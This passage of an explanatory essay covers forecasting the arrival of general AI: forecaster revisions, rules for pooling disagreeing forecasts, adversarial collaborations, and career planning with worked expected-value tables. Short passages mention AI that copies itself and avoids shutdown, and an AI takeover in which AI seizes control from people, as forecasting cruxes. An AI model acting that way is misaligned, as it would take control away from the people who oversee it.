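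Anthropic has made a bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Amodei uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made this prediction testable and expected it to have failed by mid-2027. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had also predicted what would happen along the way. Without intermediate predictions, outsiders have to wait until the deadline to judge the forecast.

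### What the record tests

A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show who is right about the gap. Among the people Epoch AI scored, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by many years about when general AI will arrive, mainly because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean for other work, which a year of accurate score predictions can't settle.

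Forecasts of time horizons can come true while AI remains much weaker in ordinary use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own research work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either. For OpenAI, the difference grew between June and October. The comparison shows that a correct forecast on one set of tasks is weak evidence about performance on another. It doesn't show that METR measured its tasks badly, because work inside a company is messier than those tasks.

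Labour market data haven't shown which forecasters are more accurate either. Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there has been none, but that result fits a long gap as well as a short one.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of what follows automated coding have changed less than its forecasts of when coding will be automated. The April 2025 scenario put superintelligence within about a year of automated coding. In February 2026, after two revisions of the coding dates, Kokotajlo's median for the same interval was still about a year, and Lifland's was about two. Forecasters revise the coding dates as new models provide evidence, but they have had almost nothing to observe about the period after automated coding, so the stability of those later forecasts isn't a sign of accuracy.

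### Are large revisions a fault?

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict which way the next revision will go. If Kokotajlo expected to move his median earlier next month, he ought to move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence. Lifland's median for general AI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. He says he discounted short forecasts at first because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

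Constantly revising a forecast back and forth can also be a fault, and it can be measured. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *p* and keeps revising it until the answer is known. If the revisions are sound, their squares should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an event that starts at 50%. A forecaster whose total is regularly much higher is reacting to noise.

Kokotajlo's dates imply that his probability of an AC by the end of 2029 rose from about 50% in January 2026 to almost 90% in August. Even if he had made that change in a single jump, it would add only about 0.16, so eight months of seemingly dramatic revisions were within the normal range. But the rule holds only on average across many questions, and one question can't show that a forecaster is reliable.

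It helps if forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends held up or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled or less. He thought the trends would more likely than not slow down. Instead they continued, and revenue more than tripled in about half a year, so his revisions in April and August followed from what he had said. But he did break the rule about predictable revisions once. In the December post he said that he had private information pointing to an earlier date and that he expected his next revision to go that way, but he left his median unchanged.

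Greenblatt's forecasts show how much a revision can depend on one trend. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every 170 days, which would let AI do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The same progress would take less than three years with the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted the following April. Neither could reliably tell which rate would last.

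Tadepalli calls the reactions to METR's November report "suspiciously asymmetric" and thinks people revised their forecasts too quickly. There was contrary evidence from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 12 times from informal polls at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, and the OpenAI question compares the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. But anyone who revised their forecasts a lot because of METR's report should be able to explain why the OpenAI survey changed their forecasts so little.

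Adding a few years to a forecast to be safe isn't a reliable correction either. Lifland did so in April 2025, and by the end of that year his caution looked justified. He did it again in December, moving AC from the model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032, but has since moved his dates earlier in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo kept the model's median that December and widened his range in both directions, which is a better response to a model that could be too early or too late.

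The next large test comes at the end of 2027. If no SAR has arrived by then, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about something they all thought likely. *My AI Predictions for 2027 (2025)*, a sceptical response to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the same date. METR's findings already put this prediction in doubt, but its author could still dispute what counts as "meaningfully".

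## How can forecasters combine views that lie so far apart?

Track records can't yet show which forecasters are right about the gap, so anyone who needs an estimate has to use conflicting forecasts. Averaging them is a poor method if the forecasters also disagree about how AI research works.

### Deferring to the range of opinion

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, everyone should spread their own forecast widely. Someone who gives a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that experts whose forecasts fall outside it see things more clearly. But if those experts are equally capable, they will turn out to be right about half the time. They also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

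Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for TED-AI ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suspects that many apparent disagreements come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, someone who says AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who says it will more likely take 10 to 20 would both be right on Ord's distribution.

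His argument is about dates, but the same reasoning favours a wide spread for the gap, because informed people disagree about that too. Uncertainty about dates wouldn't justify that spread by itself, since someone could have no idea whether automated coding will arrive in 2027 or 2047 and still be confident that general AI would follow within two years.

The AI Futures Project argues against deferring to experts because they are nowhere near a consensus and most don't seem to have thought much about forecasting general AI, since the wording of a question changed their answers so much in the 2023 survey. This is a good reason not to rely on that survey, but a weaker reply to Ord, who has in mind people who have studied the question for years, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

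Philosophers have written a lot about how to respond when an equally capable person disagrees. In David Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has grounds to assume that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, which says each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the bill itself. If one friend added correctly, the figures support that friend's answer, and someone else's error is a poor reason to halve their confidence in it. The usual reply is that feeling sure doesn't show which friend added correctly, since the one who made the error feels just as sure.

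Elga also noticed a difficulty that matters more for AI. In a dispute such as the one over abortion, people disagree about many connected questions, so each side has its own reasons to think the other's judgment is worse. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a short gap probably also disagrees with a sceptic about experiment compute, research taste and how well skills carry over to other fields. That forecaster would think the sceptic is wrong about all four questions, and so wouldn't regard the sceptic as a peer.

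If everyone reasons this way, nobody learns from anyone else, so it helps to look for evidence of reliability from outside the dispute. The little evidence that exists suggests that the two sides are about equally reliable. Whether forecasters gave early or late dates made little difference to their scores when Epoch AI assessed the 2025 predictions. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

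Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical beliefs must end up with the same probability once their probabilities are common knowledge, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains. Critics doubt that people ever start from identical beliefs. AI forecasters clearly don't, as their attempts to persuade each other have shown, so the theorem doesn't rule out lasting disagreement among them.

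Deference also has a practical weakness, which is that a distribution copied from other people goes out of date as new evidence appears. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, but he wrote before METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Anyone who adopts his numbers now has to decide how much that assessment should change them, which takes the kind of judgment that deference was supposed to avoid.

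### Pooling the numbers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a gap under two years at 99%, 50% and 10%. The plain average is 53%. Many forecasters would average the log odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the experts' odds are 99, 1 and 1/9. The calculation is then:

- average log odds = (ln 99 + ln 1 + ln 1/9) ÷ 3 = (4.60 + 0 − 2.20) ÷ 3 = 0.80
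- pooled odds = e^0.80 = 2.2, which is a probability of 69%

A third rule multiplies the odds together. That gives odds of 11, or 92%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability for two sources. For three experts, their reasoning gives:

| Rule | Result | A situation in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|
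| Average the probabilities | 53% | One expert has the right picture of AI research, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Average the log odds | 69% | Each expert has separate evidence but exaggerates it, so that their log odds are three times too large |
| Multiply the odds | 92% | Each expert has separate evidence and judges it correctly, and all three started from 50% |

Averaging log odds is also correct when the experts are all repeating the same evidence, but then they should all give the same number. The result of multiplying depends heavily on the probability the experts started from. If all three had started from 25%, the one who now says 50% would have seen evidence for a short gap, and the combined estimate would be 99%. If they had started from 75%, it would be 55%.

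Forecasters mostly read the same benchmark results and METR reports, so multiplying their odds would count that evidence several times. They differ because one expects automated research to accelerate and another expects a shortage of chips or data to hold it back. If one of these views is right and a reader can't tell which, the natural choice is to average the probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this in a similar case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader doesn't know whom to trust. The average probability is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

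The two rules also treat extreme answers differently. If the first expert says 99.9% instead of 99%, the average hardly moves, but the log-odds result jumps from 69% to 83%. Under log odds, an expert who claims to be certain determines the result alone. People who favour log odds see some merit in this sensitivity, because someone with inside knowledge ought to be able to move the result a lot. That makes sense when extreme answers come from better information, but nobody has observed a gap, so it's hard to see what information could justify 99.9%. The plain average is therefore the safer default.

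Averaging probabilities can go wrong when news arrives, though. Suppose a new report should double everyone's odds of a short gap. If each expert updates and the reader averages again, the result is 61%. If the reader instead doubles the odds of the old average, the result is 69%. The second result is correct because the experts who thought a short gap more likely also thought such a report more likely, so their views should now count for more. Averaging log odds gives 82% in either order.

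Research hasn't found a clearly best way to combine forecasts. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which averaging log odds and then moving the result further from 50% improved scores. The second step can help if each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. On about 850 Metaculus questions with known answers, averaging log odds scored slightly better than plain averages, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped about twice as much as switching to log odds.

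Results from AI forecasters are no clearer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log odds over repeated forecasts doesn't consistently beat plain averaging. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a supervising AI reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event, and the system matched superforecasters on one benchmark. But it also searches the news and corrects for known biases, so its score doesn't show how much the reconciling helped.

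If forecasters are scored by squared error, the plain average of their forecasts never does worse than the experts do on average. In the example, if the gap turns out to be short, the experts' squared errors average 0.35 and the pooled forecast's is 0.22. If it turns out to be long, the figures are 0.41 and 0.28. The best expert still does better than the pooled forecast, but nobody knows in advance who that is.

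Most of this research uses questions that are settled within months or a few years. When every answer lies between 10% and 90%, averaging the probabilities and averaging their log odds usually give results within about 3 percentage points of each other. Here the results differ by 16 points, so the choice of method matters most for the kind of question on which this research is least helpful.

When forecasters combine estimates of a length of time, pooling whole distributions works better than averaging medians. If one expert expects a gap of about a year and another expects about 20, the average is 10.5 years, which neither thinks likely. Mixing their distributions gives roughly even chances of a very short gap and a very long one, which represents their views more fairly. Ord thinks mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice.

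### Adjusting a model by judgment

Forecasters who have a model can also adjust its output for what they think it leaves out. Eli Lifland did this when he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder (AC) from 43% to 60%. He thought the model left out the effects on chip-making and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. He also expected the model's unknown mistakes to make its forecast too fast on balance, but he gave this less weight than the other factors.

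In 57% of the simulated futures, superintelligence took more than three years. Lifland moved 17 points out of that group, which amounts to assuming that the missing factors would bring about three in ten of those slow futures under three years. For superintelligence within one year, he raised the probability only from 26% to 30%, which amounts to speeding up about one in twenty of the futures that took longer than a year. The smaller adjustment fits his reasoning, since automating chip production takes longer than improving software. Someone who finds three in ten too high can use one in ten, which gives a 49% chance of superintelligence within three years instead of 60%.

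No rule determines how large such an adjustment should be, which is a weakness of this method. For the date of AC itself, Lifland adjusted the other way, partly because he worried that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model assumed. Kokotajlo noticed that the same model clashed with his intuition but mostly went with the model. Publishing the model's number next to the adjusted one, as Lifland does, at least lets readers see how much of the forecast is judgment.

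### Getting opponents to explain the difference

Forecasters can also bring opponents together to look for where they differ. The most thorough attempt was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents investigate their dispute together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

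One group had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other had 11 experts who were worried about AI, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

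The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit the debate for their change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

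Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

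The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Both habits can affect estimates of the gap. The case for a short gap has many steps, so someone who distrusts such arguments will probably expect a longer one even after seeing good evidence for each step.

Other attempts at persuasion have had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters held discussions for four months, with rewards for good arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is slightly more hopeful. Among academics who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and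 41% said it was complicated.

A smaller study addresses the gap more directly. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

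Participants then gave estimates for a scenario in which, by 2027, AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, removing most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Outperforming people on day-long research tasks would have made little difference, since many participants already expected AI to do that.

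The two groups remained far apart on what faster research would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that research sped up threefold, or even tenfold, didn't eliminate the difference. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this.

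So evidence about research speed might settle one argument without changing the one about general AI. But this was a pilot with 18 people, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also recorded how people said they would react to a hypothetical result, and they may react differently to a real one.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop about automated AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held the private workshop over a day and a half in July 2025. Participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society met to explore the disagreement through discussion. They ended without a consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

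The participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and obstacles give way soon after they appear.
- *Fizzle.* AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep the acceleration going.
- *Amdahl's law.* The activities that AI can't do hold back the rest.
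- *Expanding pie.* Each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do.

People who hold these pictures can explain away the same evidence. In mid-2025, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign that its general intelligence was limited, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that AI would soon catch up. Models have since become much better at operating computers, which supports the fast-progress view on that point. But those who expected slow progress can reply that AI first masters the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

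Forecasters who give similar numbers may still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Yet some panellists thought the construction boom was a bubble, while others thought AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue, so their forecasts for the years after 2030 could be very different.

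### Conditional forecasts and warning signs

Forecasters who won't change their minds now can say in advance what would change them. A conditional forecast gives one probability if some event happens and another if it doesn't. For example, the event might be that, by the time AI automates coding, it can learn an unfamiliar office job from about as many examples as a person needs.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Difference |
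|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Chance of a gap under two years if it appears | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Chance of a gap under two years if it doesn't | 65% | 10% | 55 points |
| Overall chance of a gap under two years | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The last row follows from the others. For A, 60% of 90% plus 40% of 65% is 80%. If the sign appears, A and B's disagreement halves, and if it doesn't, they remain almost as far apart. Real cruxes tend to be weaker than this one. The best one Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink a typical disagreement of 22.7 points by only 1.2 points.

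Good signs are hard to find, but a deliberate search helps. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how each possible answer would affect their own estimates. They then scored each question by how far it should be expected to move a forecast, given how likely each answer was, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the study were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample was tiny, and the process took a lot of work.

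Nobody has run a similar search for the gap, but some of the measures that Toner and colleagues recommend would be useful for it. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that would support the expanding pie view. If AI needs less and less data to learn a new task as research becomes more automated, skill at AI research is more likely to spread to other fields. It would also help to know how well practice in simulation works outside AI research, because in many sciences even the best experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next.

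Warning signs can come too late to be useful. Tests of engineering skill exist, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for coming up with research ideas or directing a whole research programme. AI may show little progress on those two skills until shortly before it can do everything else. AI companies also hold most of the relevant data, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw.

### When a single probability isn't enough

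Forecasters call it *deep uncertainty* when informed people disagree about both the right model and the probabilities. The gap is a good example. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of this uncertainty is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you *know* of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the sides you haven't seen.

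Someone who gives a 25% chance of a short gap might have strong evidence that the gap will probably be long, or might know almost nothing, with slightly more evidence for a long gap than for a short one. A reader should respond differently to each case, so Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for a short gap and how strong it is against one.

The answers can greatly change a pooled forecast. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that an event will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent certainty that it won't, a standard method of combining evidence gives 4%. If they represent not knowing, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

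Lohn admits that the available methods can give strange and varied answers, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. Belief and Plausibility also don't settle what to do when, for example, the Belief in a short gap is 5% and the Plausibility is 90%. The two questions are more useful than the calculations, because they show whether two forecasters disagree about the evidence or only about how much they don't know.

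A single probability is still useful when every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice. Tammet and colleagues point out that different pooling rules often lead to the same choice. The three results for the experts above were 53%, 69% and 92%, so someone who would act on any probability above 50% doesn't need to choose between them. A single number also suits small decisions that people make many times, because the errors tend to average out. Others can also score the forecast later.

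A range is better when the choice depends on where in the range the truth lies. Someone who would act only above 60% would act on the log odds result but not on the average, so reporting either number alone would hide that the decision depends on the pooling rule.

Scenarios are better when the possible futures differ in kind. Each of the workshop's four pictures could become a scenario with its own early signs and range for the gap. Scenarios work best with rough probabilities attached. Ord does this with Kokotajlo's forecast by dividing it into US presidential terms: transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who prepared only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two thirds of the probability.

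Readers easily mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction, as much of the press did with *AI 2027*. If scenarios come without probabilities, readers may also pick whichever one suits them. Ord compares such readers to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

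## How should someone plan a career when the gap could be one year or thirty?

Rough scenarios with probabilities are enough to compare careers. A person can list a few ways the future could go, give each a probability, and estimate how much each career would achieve in each scenario. A career's expected value is the sum of its estimates, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario.

The scenarios should differ in how long the person's work will stay useful. For many office jobs, that is roughly the time until AI automates coding, plus the gap, plus the time employers take to adopt general AI. Someone who hopes to influence how AI develops may have much less time, because the important decisions could be made before most employers adopt general AI.

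### A worked example

For example, someone might choose between starting work now, producing 2 units of useful work a year, and training for three years, then producing 5 a year. They estimate a 30% chance that the work stays useful for 2 more years, a 40% chance for 6 and a 30% chance for 20.

| Option | 2 years (30%) | 6 years (40%) | 20 years (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 4 | 12 | 40 | 18 |
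| Train for 3 years first | 0 | 15 | 85 | 31.5 |

Training has a much higher expected value than starting now, even though it achieves nothing in the 2-year case and only slightly more than starting now in the 6-year case. Its expected loss in the first case and expected gain in the second are both 1.2 units, so they cancel out, and its whole lead comes from the 20-year case.

The numbers are invented, so it helps to see how far each would have to move, on its own, to change the answer:

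| Input | In the example | Starting now wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the 2-year case (the other two keep their proportions) | 30% | Above 84% |
| Output after training | 5 units a year | Below about 2.9 |
| Length of training | 3 years | More than 8 years |
| Importance of each unit of work in the 2-year case | Same as in the other cases | More than about 12 times as great |

This person could be badly wrong about the dates and still choose correctly. Overrating the training is an easier way to go wrong, since many courses raise output by less than half. Several small errors can also add up. A six-year course has an expected value of 21, only 3 units more than starting now, and it is the worse choice if work in the 2-year case is more than 3.5 times as important.

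### Arguments for planning around short timelines

Many people who advise planning for powerful AI to arrive early think that work matters more in that case (the last row of the table above), even if it isn't the most likely one. Delaney collects the main reasons in *What timelines to act on*. Fewer people will have had time to work on AI safety, so each contributes more. AI that arrives soon will also resemble today's, which makes it easier to prepare for. And if a catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger probably lies in the cases where AI arrives unusually early.

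The last reason can also support the opposite plan. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is *very* likely may conclude that it can be avoided only with plenty of time, and so plan for a late arrival.

Some advice on policy careers assumes that the next one to four years will decide most of what matters. On this view, people can influence policy only in a few short, unpredictable periods, such as the weeks after a serious incident. A six-year PhD then looks like a mistake, and the best preparation is to work near decision-makers and stay free to move quickly. Parts of AI policy may be so new that a newcomer can master a narrow topic in about a year. If so, the case for this advice is stronger than the worked example suggests, because training takes less time and early work matters more.

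Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, partly quantifies how much more important early work could be. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from people, is worth only as much as the future it saves. Taylor and MacAskill think that future would probably be worse if full automation came by 2027, mainly because a handful of people would be more likely to seize power. The 2035 future is 29% more valuable than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more valuable by MacAskill's.

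With those figures, a year of work would have to reduce takeover risk 16 to 19 times as much in the short case to reach the worked example's factor of 12. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would achieve at least 30% to 50% more in the short case, which is enough to make it the better one to aim at. An advantage of that size is much too small to justify skipping training that makes someone two and a half times as productive. They call the work a rough research note and say they might have ranked the short case highest if they had made the estimates on another day.

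A simpler approach is to choose a horizon, such as four years, and plan as if one's present kind of work would end then. In the worked example, starting now produces 8 units in four years and training produces 5, so someone using this rule would start now. But that option has the lower expected value once the 20-year case, where training does best, is included. A fixed horizon is more useful for setting a pace. With four years left, each month is about 2% of the time, so wasted months matter, but there is still time to learn.

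Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 under the Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that Toby Ord divided into presidential terms, and in the early or mid 2030s under Ord's own forecast. In the worked example, the 30% date falls on the boundary between the 2-year case, where starting now is better, and the 6-year case, where training is better. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and agrees that in theory people should weigh their impact across all possible dates.

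### When slow projects are still worth starting

Ord, writing for Forethought in March 2026, lists efforts that rarely produce results within three years but can achieve a great deal later, such as completing a PhD, writing a book, founding an organisation or a research field, and rising through a government. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He saw a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

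The same calculation applies to any project that achieves nothing if AI arrives first. With a 20% chance of being too late, the project has to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that needs the same resources but produces results immediately. With a 50% chance it has to be twice as valuable, and with an 80% chance five times. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. For someone who treats TED-AI's arrival as the deadline, a project finishing at the start of 2028 would have to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as valuable, and one finishing later would have to be more valuable still.

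Some projects clear that bar easily. In a July interview described in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose half its expected value, but says this matters little if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. His example in the March essay is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. He launched it with MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But most new organisations and books achieve far less, so a planner has to multiply the hoped-for impact by the chance of achieving it. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

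A project that AI overtakes may still be worth something. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI researchers, who would then have a wider range of approaches to choose from. This argument applies much better to research than to a half-finished law degree. If three years of training produced notes or early results worth even 2 units in the 2-year case, the factor of 12 in the worked example would double to about 24.

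Long-term plans also have to work after the world has changed. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies could be leading in AI, China could be making its own advanced chips, and unemployment could have changed what voters want. He therefore advises people with long-term plans to spend less time on AI news and to avoid depending on whoever is in power now. By the same reasoning, becoming an expert in one AI company's internal rules makes sense mainly if the timeline is short, even for someone who expects to use that knowledge for decades.

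### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In an interview for its podcast in May 2026, he described three possible futures:

- AI companies are right about their own progress. They have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and general AI follows around 2030, or even in 2028 or 2029.
- The companies are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
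- Today's methods stop working and more computing power becomes too expensive. Progress then levels off, perhaps for several decades.

He thinks most younger people should lean towards the second scenario. A student who starts college now might not have graduated if general AI comes in 2029. After ten years of working their way up in government, the same person might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the first scenario.

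In the worked example, ten times the influence means 20 units a year. Someone who achieves nothing for ten years and then produces 20 units a year has an expected value of 60 units, all from the 20-year case, against 18 for starting now. If the chance of the 20-year case were 5% instead of 30%, and the other 25 percentage points went to the 6-year case, building influence first would be worth 10 units and starting now would be worth 11.

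Ten years of preparation would also end late in Todd's second scenario, in which an automated researcher arrives by the early 2030s. It would be useful in that scenario only if general AI took several more years to follow, or if governments still had important decisions to make after it arrived. A student who chooses this path is therefore counting on a long gap, a long plateau or slow adoption. Two or three years of preparation would suit the second scenario better.

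Someone should keep preparing for as long as their ability to help grows fast enough to make up for the fall in the value of help. If their ability grows by 30% a year while the value of help falls by 15%, another year of preparation raises their impact by about 10%. For most people, growth becomes too slow once they have learned the basics of the job. Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's growing ability crosses the falling value of help, but strictly, the comparison is between how fast each is changing.

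### Waiting, testing and changing course

A choice that someone can change later is worth more than one they can't. Delaney uses this as another argument for starting with short timelines, since people can make new plans if AI turns out to be slow but can't recover lost time if it turns out to be fast. The worker in the example has two other options that leave room to change plans. One is a three-month course that raises output from 2 units a year to 3. The other is to work for a year, see whether the 2-year case is coming true, and begin the three-year training if it isn't.

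| Option | 2 years (30%) | 6 years (40%) | 20 years (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 4 | 12 | 40 | 18 |
| Train for 3 years first | 0 | 15 | 85 | 31.5 |
| Take a 3-month course, then work | 5.3 | 17.3 | 59.3 | 26.3 |
| Work for a year, then decide | 4 | 12 | 82 | 30.6 |

Working for a year first has an expected value only 0.9 units below training immediately, and it still achieves something in the worst case. It becomes the better choice once work in the 2-year case is about 1.75 times as important as in the others, which is much easier to believe than 12 times. But this depends on knowing after a year which case is true, and on the training place still being available. Delaney also notes that some long plans, such as building a movement, take many years of sequential work that nobody can rush at the end.

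The three-month course beats starting now in all three cases, so it is the better choice for anyone who has the option, whatever they think about AI. The 80,000 Hours interview describes how to make this kind of quick move into work on AI risks. The steps are to learn the basics from a reading list or short course, ask people at relevant organisations how one's skills could help, apply widely, and produce a piece of work to show employers. Todd says organisations are short of managers, recruiters and communications staff as well as researchers, but warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers has lost a few months and can spend the next year or two building a useful skill in another field.

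Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the worker could learn today exactly how long the work would stay useful, the expected value would rise only from 31.5 to 32.7, because training is already the better of the first two options in two of the three cases. If work in the 2-year case were 12 times as important, starting and training would be almost equally good, and the same knowledge would add over 14 units.

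For someone who waits a year to learn more, the end of 2027 is a useful date, because Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher by then. Job figures may be a poor guide, because employment could look normal until shortly before it falls. In Todd's example, the share of a job that AI can do grows eightfold each year, from 0.5% to 4% to 32%, and a year later AI can do nearly all of it.

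Job figures so far are also hard to interpret. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes data on firms that had begun paying for AI tools. Among the third that spent the most, staff numbers grew by 10.2% over the next two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But these firms spent an average of only $33 a month per employee, which seems too little to have caused so much hiring. Firms that were growing anyway may have bought more AI.

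### Dividing the bets between people

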